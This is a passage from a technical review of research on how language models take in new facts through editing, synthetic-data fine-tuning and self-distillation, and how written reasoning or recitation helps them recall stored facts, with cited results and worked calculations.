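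Newer editing methods have the same weakness. In *SUIT* (2025), the editor AlphaEdit scored 100 percent on alternative names, 48 percent on questions like the one about professions and zero on questions like the one about the record label's founder. Questions of the last kind never mention the edited subject, so an edit tied to that subject's name would be expected to fail on them. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports a similar pattern on MQuAKE, where AlphaEdit scored 30 to 58 percent when only the first fact had changed and 6 to 12 percent when only the second had.

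Overall scores on multi-hop questions can hide this difference. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes an editor guided by the model's internal circuits that scores 59 percent on these questions with GPT-J, far above earlier editors. But that score depends on which facts the edits changed. In one set of 300 two-hop cases from MQuAKE, the answer to 241 was the newly taught word, and ordinary fine-tuning got 81 to 89 percent of such cases right.

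The failure also occurs in larger models and on tasks other than short factual questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the edited models tasks that depended indirectly on the claims, including writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The edited models mostly failed to apply the claims, whereas models fine-tuned on many varied documents about the claims often succeeded.

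### When fine-tuned models do connect the dots

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that fine-tuning can also teach a model something that isn't in any training document. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". Each example gave one slightly inaccurate measurement from a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away, and none mentioned that City 50337 was Paris.

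Afterward, without writing out any reasoning, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time. It also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighboring countries. The food question resembles a two-hop question because the model has to get from the code name to a country and then to a dish.

This is a counterexample to the idea that models cannot use what they learn in fine-tuning, but the conditions were much more favorable than in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. GPT-3.5 saw about 5,000 different examples for each place, compared with a single question and answer for each biomedical fact. It already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect the code name to a familiar city. Treating City 50337 as Paris also makes it easier to predict distances to many cities, so training favors a representation that the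 model can use to answer other questions. A model can learn to answer "IGFBP3" to one question without forming such a representation.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found support for this explanation in Gemma 3 12B. When they fine-tuned only one layer, the change amounted to adding nearly the same vector to the hidden states, whatever the input. Training only a vector like this, and adding it wherever the code name appeared, also worked. They suggest that the vector points the model toward a concept it already has, which later layers can use as usual. However, different training runs produced quite different vectors. Fine-tuning all the layers almost completely failed on the places task, so this kind of inference depends heavily on how the model is trained.

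Treutlein and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random names. The model could often write a function's definition, including less familiar ones such as x + 883. It could also work out the input from the output, although training had only shown the opposite order. The researchers suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the model could already invert simple functions, whereas it had no existing ability that would help it reverse an arbitrary link between two names.

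Combining two of the new functions was much harder. Even after practicing on combinations of other functions, the model beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one function to the result of another. That task is the closest in the study to the Mecasermin question, because both steps depend on something the model learned only in fine-tuning.

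## Rewriting new documents so that a model can use their facts

GPT-3.5 could use what it had learned about City 50337 because it had trained on thousands of different examples. A developer who wants to teach a model the contents of a few reports usually has only one statement of each fact, but can use a language model to write more.

Suppose one document contains the invented sentence "Ilse Varn designed the Harrowby Observatory", and another says that the observatory is in the town of Pell. A typical procedure has five steps:

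1. Give the documents to a language model and have it write many new texts of several kinds:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Restatement | "Ilse Varn was the architect of the Harrowby Observatory." |
| Reversal | "The Harrowby Observatory is the work of Ilse Varn." |
| Question and answer | "What did Ilse Varn design?" "The Harrowby Observatory." |
| Inference from both documents | "The town of Pell has a building by Ilse Varn." |

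2. Check the new texts against the documents, and make sure that each one names its subject. "She designed the observatory" gives the model no name to connect with the fact. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found in early tests that accuracy fell when the texts left out details such as a story's title or a company's name.
3. Mix in ordinary text, often about 10 percent of the total, to help the model keep its other abilities.
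4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.
5. Test it on forms of question that the training data left out.

Once the training data include the reversal, "Who designed the Harrowby Observatory?" is a direct question, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model can reverse a fact. To test that, the developer has to choose some facts in advance and generate no reversals of them.

### The same facts in the prompt and in fine-tuning

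Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either by putting the training documents in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on them. They then compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers.

One test used the 3,600 short documents about invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiments. The model had to prefer the right name to three wrong ones. With the documents in the prompt, accuracy on reversals was close to 100 percent. After ordinary fine-tuning it was close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, partly because the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question.

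The other tests used nonsense words. In one, the model trained on 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to choose the conclusion "All troff are yomp" from six options. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations are enough for some of these deductions, but prompting did much better. The largest test had 2,200 short articles about 110 connected categories, modeled on real animals and objects.

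The prompt's advantage was smaller or absent under some conditions:

- In the connected articles, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, though still well below the prompt. Related facts may help. For example, a model that learns that eagles have wings has another route to the conclusion that eagles are birds.
- With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat the prompt on some tests, including deductions.
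- When training gave only one fact about a category, the prompt was hardly better than fine-tuning.
- On a made-up mathematical procedure, the prompt did better when there were few examples, but fine-tuning improved as the number grew.

Lampinen and colleagues then improved the fine-tuning data by having a model reason about it in a prompt. They prompted the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and separately gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from a particular document. Fine-tuning on the original and generated texts together raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals to close to 100 percent. On the connected articles, it often worked better than supplying the text in the prompt. Splitting the generated documents into single sentences also helped. When a document restates a fact, the model can predict the restatement from the earlier text, so it learns less from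 it.

Another model had reversed the facts while preparing the training data, and the fine-tuned model recalled the reversed versions when it answered, rather than reversing the facts itself. This is useful to a developer, but it does not remove the reversal curse.

### Recipes for larger collections

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method in which GPT-4 lists the people, places and other entities in a document, then writes about how they are related. EntiGraph expanded 1.3 million tokens of articles and stories from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, into 455 million tokens. Llama 3 8B was then trained on the expanded text, and its accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the quantity of text doubled.

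*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) trains a model on questions and answers before training it on new documents, so that it first learns how people ask for facts. On Wiki2023, a dataset based on Wikipedia, this worked better than the usual order, which puts the questions last. This result is consistent with the biography experiments, where questions made facts extractable if they came early enough in training.

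In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the generating model propose ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or quizzing itself, and then apply them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Training on about 4 billion generated words gave 25.7 percent accuracy with paraphrases, 47.9 percent with questions and answers, and 66.3 percent with Active Reading. Without this training, the model scored 7.4 percent, or 65.9 percent with the relevant articles in its prompt. Llama's pretraining data probably included these articles, so some of the gain may come from facts the model had already stored but could not recall.

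*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed instructions to generate new text from documents, asking for things like key concepts, case studies and a teacher's explanation. For 200 passages from the reading test SQuAD, this produced about 4,000 times as much text as the originals. After training on it, Qwen2.5-7B answered 91.3 percent of the questions without the passages, almost the same as the 91.4 percent it scored with them. The choice of instructions mattered less than the quantity of text. Paraphrases alone reached 86.9 percent at the same scale, while an earlier setup with only five generated texts per passage reached 58.2 percent.

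Han and colleagues' Synthetic Mixed Training is arguably the strongest method of 2026. It combines equal amounts of generated questions and generated documents, with each document focused on one question. The answers include short explanations because training on bare answers worked poorly. In five of six comparisons, the trained models did better than the original models did with retrieval, which searches the documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt.

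| Method | Generated text | Test | Score (%) | For comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 455 million tokens | QuALITY | 56.2 | 39.3 before training |
| Active Reading | 4 billion words | Wikipedia questions | 66.3 | 15.9 after training on the plain articles |
| SPA | 120 million tokens | SQuAD | 91.3 | 31.3 before training |
| Synthetic Mixed Training | 700 million tokens | QuALITY | 68.2 | 65.3 with retrieval |

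The methods cannot be ranked by their scores, even on the same test. On QuALITY, SPA scored 57.0 percent using the same model and amount of text as EntiGraph, but Han and colleagues used a newer model that had already been trained to follow instructions, and they let it write an explanation before choosing an answer.

### Better access or practice for the test

Several results suggest that rehearsing the questions in generated text doesn't fully explain the higher scores on these tests. The paraphrases of SQuAD passages raised accuracy from 31.3 to 86.9 percent without any practice questions. Han and colleagues also found that mixing documents about the QuALITY stories with questions about unrelated medical records worked better than using the documents alone. Questions about the stories themselves helped even more, so those questions probably taught both facts and a way of recalling them.

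Lin and colleagues tried telling the generating model what kind of test would follow. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 66.3 percent on the Wikipedia questions but fell from 26.8 to 25.2 percent on FinanceBench, a test about company reports. If the gains came mainly from rehearsal, this hint should have helped more.

Rewriting documents is much less certain to help with questions that combine facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, varied biographies alone did not make such questions answerable. Lampinen and colleagues found that categories with only one known fact remained difficult even with the generated inferences.

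Tang and colleagues report a more favorable result on questions that require several news articles, where SPA raised Qwen2.5-7B from 60.9 to 86.6 percent. But the model scored 60.9 percent before training on the articles, so it could answer many of the questions without them, and the gain is weak evidence that it learned to combine new facts. Until a test rules out such answers, a developer who needs a model to use reversed or combined facts should write them into the training text.

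### Generated errors and computing costs

A generating model may falsely write that Ilse Varn was an astronomer, and a model trained on that text will learn the error as readily as the truth. SPA therefore instructs the generating model to keep strictly to the source. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports that curating the training data raised accuracy by 28 points on a collection of 15 documents, a larger gain than switching to EntiGraph-style data.

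Han and colleagues estimate the computation for their largest run, in which a model with 70 billion weights wrote 700 million tokens to train one with 8 billion:

2 × (70 billion) × (700 million) + 6 × (8 billion) × (700 million) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

The first term, for writing the text, accounts for about three-quarters of the total. An Nvidia H100 chip would need 18.5 hours at its full rated speed, which real training does not reach. That is practical for a few hundred stories, but the time needed grows with the collection. Larger models need less text to match retrieval on QuALITY. The researchers estimate that a 14-billion-weight model needs about 100 times the original amount, and a 1.7-billion-weight model about 800 times.

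A larger collection also makes each fact harder to learn. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Raising the learning rate helped the model learn more facts but damaged its existing abilities. Adding much more ordinary text repaired that damage and restored accuracy on the original questions.

### Losing access to older facts

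Training a model on new facts can also make it give wrong answers about facts it used to recall. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these reached 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only facts the model could already recall, accuracy ended at 96 percent, so the new facts caused the loss.

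To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. They also made two intermediate versions by replacing parts of the names with pieces of identifiers. These are the results after 10,000 new facts:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities in the original model | Drop in accuracy on older facts (points) |
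|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the drop was 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the identifiers. A general shortage of storage space would have caused similar losses in both cases.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of memory, in which each name has a vector and the weights link it to an answer:

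change in an old fact's score = effect of the update on that answer × overlap between the two names' vectors

Suppose training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" by 1 for Bergadena. If Milan's vector has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, the score of "Greece" also rises by 0.7 for Milan, compared with 0.1 if the overlap is 0.1. The effects of many updates partly cancel out, but their spread grows with the number of new facts and the square of the overlap. Eventually a wrong country can score higher than Italy for Milan. New documents usually concern people and places with ordinary names, so the realistic names are the better guide for developers.

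The remedy is a form of self-distillation, different from the layer-wise method that Dai and colleagues used for chaining facts. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model briefly on familiar facts and save a copy. They then train on all the facts with an extra term in the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + difference between the saved copy's predictions and the current model's

This reduced the drop in accuracy on older facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves worked much less well. Training only the attention layers also protected older facts, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new ones. That method therefore suits developers who want to change a model's behavior without adding knowledge.

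Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some of the lost facts may still be in the weights. Their tests cannot confirm this because they only asked the model questions. Asking it to continue the original passages, as WikiProfile does, would help separate facts that fine-tuning erased from those it made harder to recall. The experiments also taught each new fact as a question and answer, so training on rewritten documents could cause a larger or smaller loss.

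Another approach trains the model without rewriting the documents. A model with the document in its prompt acts as the teacher, and a copy without the document learns to match its predictions. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) let the copy write the practice answers but have the teacher supply a token wherever their predictions differ sharply. After training on chemistry questions this way, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six general benchmarks fell by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 when the copy wrote everything and 6.6 when the teacher did. These benchmarks mostly measure general abilities, so they do not show how many individual facts the model lost.

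The best source of practice answers may depend on the material. In the tests by Talaei and colleagues, answers written by the copy eventually led to higher accuracy than answers written by the teacher. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the opposite on two sets of questions about documents. Its explanation is that the copy learns least efficiently where the document contains details the copy could not have worked out itself.

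## Reciting facts or reasoning before answering

A model that fails to answer a question directly can sometimes answer it after writing other text. The weights stay the same, so the improvement must come from better access to the knowledge stored in them, from inference, or from luckier guessing.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, introduced an early method of this kind, called recitation. They compare the model to a student who has to give the tenth decimal of pi. The student has probably never read that the tenth decimal is 5, but can recite 3.1415926535 and count. A language model has likewise had far more practice at continuing passages than at answering questions. The method has three steps:

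1. Show the model a few questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, followed by the new question. The model writes a passage for the new question from memory.
2. Put that passage in the prompt and have the model answer the question.
3. Repeat this with up to 20 different passages and take the most common answer.

Reciting several passages helps because the same fact can appear on several pages. A model might remember that Queen Elizabeth II opened London Bridge in March 1973 from a page about the bridge or from one about that month. For two-hop questions, the model writes two passages in a row, and the second can use a name from the first.

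On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, recitation raised the scores of four models by about 3 to 4 points. Google's PaLM 62B, for example, went from 25.8 to 28.7 percent. Recitation used a vote among 20 answers, while the direct score came from a single answer, so voting may explain part of the gain. It probably explains little, because *Beyond Reasoning* reports that a vote among 32 direct answers barely improved newer models. HotpotQA's two-hop questions offer a fairer comparison. On these, PaLM scored 26.5 percent with recitation and 23.7 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with 20 samples each. Its direct score was 20.5 percent.

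The method depends on the quality of the passages. Sun and colleagues checked whether each passage written by UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, contained the answer to its trivia question. From their counts, the final answer was right about four times as often when it did:

33.6 / (33.6 + 7.9) ≈ 81 percent with the answer in the passage

12.1 / (12.1 + 46.4) ≈ 21 percent without it

For 21 percent of the questions, none of the 20 passages contained the answer. On Natural Questions, UL2 scored 14.2 percent with its own passages and 41.0 percent with the correct Wikipedia passage.

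Recitation still helps some newer models. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Recitation raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51.6 to 57.4 percent, while asking the model to reason step by step made no difference. Qwen3-8B, which was trained to reason, scored 50.9 percent when answering directly, 58.5 percent with recitation and 60.1 percent with its own reasoning. The prompts also contained up to ten related facts from documents, with the answer removed, so these scores do not measure pure recall. They do suggest that reasoning models already get most of the benefit of recitation without being prompted to recite.

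### Why a hundred attempts reveal more than one

Written reasoning clearly helps with mathematics or two-hop questions, but it is less obvious why it should help with a question that needs only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with thinking on or off. They used 1,000 difficult questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a certain book.

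They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If every attempt at a question has an independent probability p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Two invented cases show why the number of attempts matters:

| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fact A: pass@1 | 20% | 60% |
| Fact A: pass@100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
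| Fact B: pass@1 | 0.01% | 3% |
| Fact B: pass@100 | 1% | 95% |

Thinking improves the first attempt far more for fact A, but the model could already produce that answer without thinking. It could almost never produce fact B without thinking. A gap between the results with and without thinking at 100 attempts is therefore evidence that thinking lets the model produce additional answers, whereas a gap at one attempt may only mean that thinking makes answers it could already produce more likely.

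Thinking before answering raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap between results with and without thinking often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Breaking complex questions into steps doesn't seem to be the main reason thinking helps. About 90 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and thinking helped with these about as much as with the rest, although the comparison is imprecise because there were few complex questions.

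More varied guessing can also raise pass@100, since a model that has to name a year may hit the right one if it tries enough of them. Gekhman and colleagues limited this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing relations with many possible answers, such as authors and spouses. They then used Gemini-2.5-Flash to study what in the thinking helps.

### Extra computation

Adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question helped Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answer two-hop questions. To test whether meaningless text also helps a model recall a single fact, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had it answer again. First-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

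A model might also do better with thinking switched on simply because it was trained more in that mode. In a control test, thinking stayed on but "Let me think." appeared only once. This worked consistently less well than the full-length filler, so the length itself matters.

One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without thinking. With thinking, it correctly answered 2018, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but answered incorrectly with the single phrase.

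On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then declined at each doubling up to 16,000. No amount of filler matched real thinking across the full range of attempts, but filler came close on the first attempt. Real thinking scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent on slightly smaller versions of the two question sets, so filler provided at least three-quarters of the improvement. The content of the thinking seems to matter more for answers that a model reaches only after many attempts.

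### Related facts

The reasoning on these questions rarely contains a step-by-step derivation. More often, the model lists possible answers and recalls facts about the topic. Gekhman and colleagues propose that writing related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which they call factual priming. They tested this in four steps:

1. Extract the facts from the model's reasoning with another language model.
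2. Remove facts that only repeat the question.
3. Remove statements that identify either the correct answer or the model's chosen answer as the answer to the question.
4. Put the remaining facts in the prompt and have the original model answer with thinking off.

The list recovered most of the improvement from thinking. It also worked considerably better than filler of similar length, which repeated that the context contained no factual information. The model did even better with thinking on and the list in place of its reasoning. This version also beat filler of the same length, and on EntityQuestions it matched full thinking with far less text.

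One question asks for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the same list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

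This example is much like reciting the digits of pi, because the first nine kings lead naturally to the tenth. In other cases, related facts may help by adding names to the text. If recall starts from a name, as Geva and colleagues found, each new name gives the model another starting point for recall.

The filter in the third step keeps facts that mention the answer without tying it to the question, so the model might only have to recognize the answer in the list. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler. Some of the remaining facts may describe the answer without naming it, since the answer may have influenced which facts the model wrote. These facts would then work as hints, though the model would have retrieved them from its own weights.

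### Recall, inference or repeated guessing

WikiProfile can test more directly whether thinking retrieves stored facts, because it checks separately whether the weights hold each fact. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that reasoning models could not recall directly, but at most about 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. These rates follow from the shares of the five profiles. For GPT-5, for example:

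21.5 / (21.5 + 12.2) ≈ 0.64

| Model | Stored facts recovered (%) | Facts not stored but answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 17 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21 | 2 |

The last two models have no special training in reasoning and were only prompted to reason step by step. The right-hand figure for Gemini-3-Pro is based on only about 40 facts, because the model had stored nearly everything. GPT-5-mini is a better comparison because there were about 360 facts it had not stored.

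The contrast supports the recall explanation, but it probably overstates how much storage matters. The model may have narrowly missed only one of the four direct and reverse questions about a stored fact, but it probably missed all four about a fact it never stored and needs much more help to get those right.

Thinking also narrows the gaps between types of question. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. In points this is true, but weaker recall also leaves more room to improve. As a share of the failures, GPT-5's gains were nearly equal:

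direct: 12 / 17.1 ≈ 70 percent

reverse: 19 / 26 ≈ 73 percent

Thinking fixed about 73 percent of Gemini-3-Pro's failures on popular facts but 55 percent of those on rare facts, so rare facts remain harder to recall even with thinking. On reverse questions, a model may do better if it lists candidate names and checks what it knows about each one. This would let it use the forward link, as it apparently can in multiple choice.

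Repeated guessing cannot explain most of the improvement in reasoning models. If thinking only made answers more varied, a model that had been wrong on all eight attempts at a question might be right on two, but not on seven or eight. But in GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and several related models, thinking raised the number of questions that the model answered correctly almost every time.

Gemma 3 behaved differently. When prompted to reason step by step, the three larger versions answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently. More varied guessing is the better explanation for this result. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. Training in reasoning may make thinking reliable for recall, but the model families also differ in size and other parts of their training.

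Inference is harder to rule out, because a model could work out an answer from the related facts it writes down. Calderon and colleagues argue that recall is the simpler explanation when the model has stored the answer and the question needs only one fact. The filler experiments support this, since a page of "Let me think." contains no facts to infer from. The model could still combine facts internally while it processes the filler, but there is little reason to think a single-fact question requires that.

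### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model that recalls facts before answering can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 samples of reasoning per question, using a language model with web search. They left out samples with no facts or with facts that the search could not settle. The rest either contained only correct facts or at least one false one:

| Question set | Correct answers when all facts were true (%) | Correct answers when at least one was false (%) |
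|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Hard questions could produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, which would create this pattern even if the invented facts did no harm. The researchers therefore also compared samples whose reasoning contained a false fact with samples for the same question whose reasoning contained only true ones, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the rate of correct answers in the first group against the rate in the second. The fitted line should have a slope of about 1 if false facts made no difference, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

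The effect is much smaller than the table suggests and may be smaller still. Some of the rates rest on only ten samples, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. The average difference within each question would be a better measure. Even a clear difference would not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because both could come from the same failed recall.

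Choosing better reasoning could improve accuracy. In a simulation, keeping only the samples that stated some facts raised the expected score on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 30.2 percent, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3 percent. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised the score from 56.9 percent to 58.4 and 59.8 percent, respectively. This filtering has limited practical use, because a system that can search the web to check each fact could search for the answer instead. Rewarding correct intermediate facts during training would be more useful, but the researchers only suggest this and did not test it.

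### Training models to reason for recall

Developers usually train models to reason on mathematics and programming problems. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, argue that models trained this way don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. They found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the scores of four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 points. On mathematics, three of the models' scores fell slightly, but GPT-5.2's rose by 1.2 points, about as much as on recall, so the difference between recall and mathematics doesn't appear in every model.

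They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, and training rewarded only the answer: 1 point for an exact match and half a point for a longer answer that contained the right one, with a small penalty for the wrong format. These are the results on new questions, under a scoring method that accepts longer answers:

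| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The SimpleQA gain was not statistically significant. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose much more, from 36.5 to 63.6 percent, but much of that increase probably came from the model learning to give short answers. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful reasoning raised the TriviaQA score in the table to only 63.8 percent.

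Training made the reasoning slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average for TriviaQA, but not visibly better. When Ma and Hewitt asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered several names and settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote that the answer was Rudyard Kipling, without considering other names. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better direct recall. Testing the trained model with its reasoning switched off would help to show how much.

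Reinforcement learning can improve direct recall. *Beyond Reasoning* trained models to answer immediately and removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent on Natural Questions, and the average relative gain across three models and several question sets was about 27 percent. Prompting the original models to reason step by step helped less, and in some cases did not help.

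With 256 attempts, however, the untrained models could usually reach the same answers, as with fact A above. Thinking can also bring up answers like fact B, so the two methods may complement each other. The most useful training questions were the ones the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18 percent of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83 percent of the full gain. This was possible because the model still answered some of them correctly during training.

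Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested whether such training could improve access to facts unrelated to the training questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions it could not answer and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of web text. They then tested it on other kinds of facts that were common in that text but that the model had failed to recall in three attempts. It answered 10.1 percent of them correctly, compared with 1.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Since training supplied none of these answers, the gain is good evidence of better access.

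The model also had to keep learning from new attempts. Fine-tuning on correct answers it had generated before training gave 2.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent when it generated new ones throughout training.

A prompt can replace some of this training when the facts have a known structure. In a multiple-choice test on medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1 percent when it answered directly and 71.7 percent when prompted to work through the hierarchy of codes first. DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, scored 77.8 and 79.2 percent, respectively.

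Ying and colleagues trained models to write useful facts. The model receives a question with a few related facts and adds the missing links. A separate copy, which does not change during training, then answers the question using all of this text, and the first model gets a reward if the answer is correct. A second round of training teaches the first model to reason and answer by itself. On four question sets not used in its training, Qwen3-8B averaged 41.4 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for its original reasoning and 37.2 percent for recitation. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.9 percent, barely above the 38.2 percent that recitation achieved without training. The reward depends on the final answer, so it does not directly penalize a false fact that happens to lead to the right answer.

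### Where writing first does not help

Making a model think for longer helps much less than having it think at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without outside information. For most of them, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce invented answers, and for GPT-5 mini it increased invented answers. Longer reasoning can lead a model to make up details that support its first guess, and to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined. The tests compared different amounts of thinking, so the results are consistent with a benefit from switching thinking on.

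Reasoning can also make a simple lookup less accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 to find the closest category that two patent codes share, and scored the path each model gave through the hierarchy. On the shortest paths, V3 scored 0.87 and R1, the reasoning model, scored 0.73. R1 did better on longer paths, but the exact length at which it overtakes V3 is uncertain because there were only 20 questions at each length.

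Imitating another model's reasoning may not be enough either. A Qwen2.5-32B model trained on R1's responses did worse on the medical codes than a version with ordinary instruction training. In 80 percent of the 40 wrong answers the researchers examined, the model wrote words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess.

Finally, reasoning helps only if the model has some way to get from the question to the answer. Writing out the steps let models combine newly taught facts, but it did little to help the models that Allen-Zhu and Li asked to name a person from a list of attributes. A commercial model might get around this by listing likely names and checking them, but only if it lists the right one. It may never do so for an obscure person with no obvious connection to the clues.
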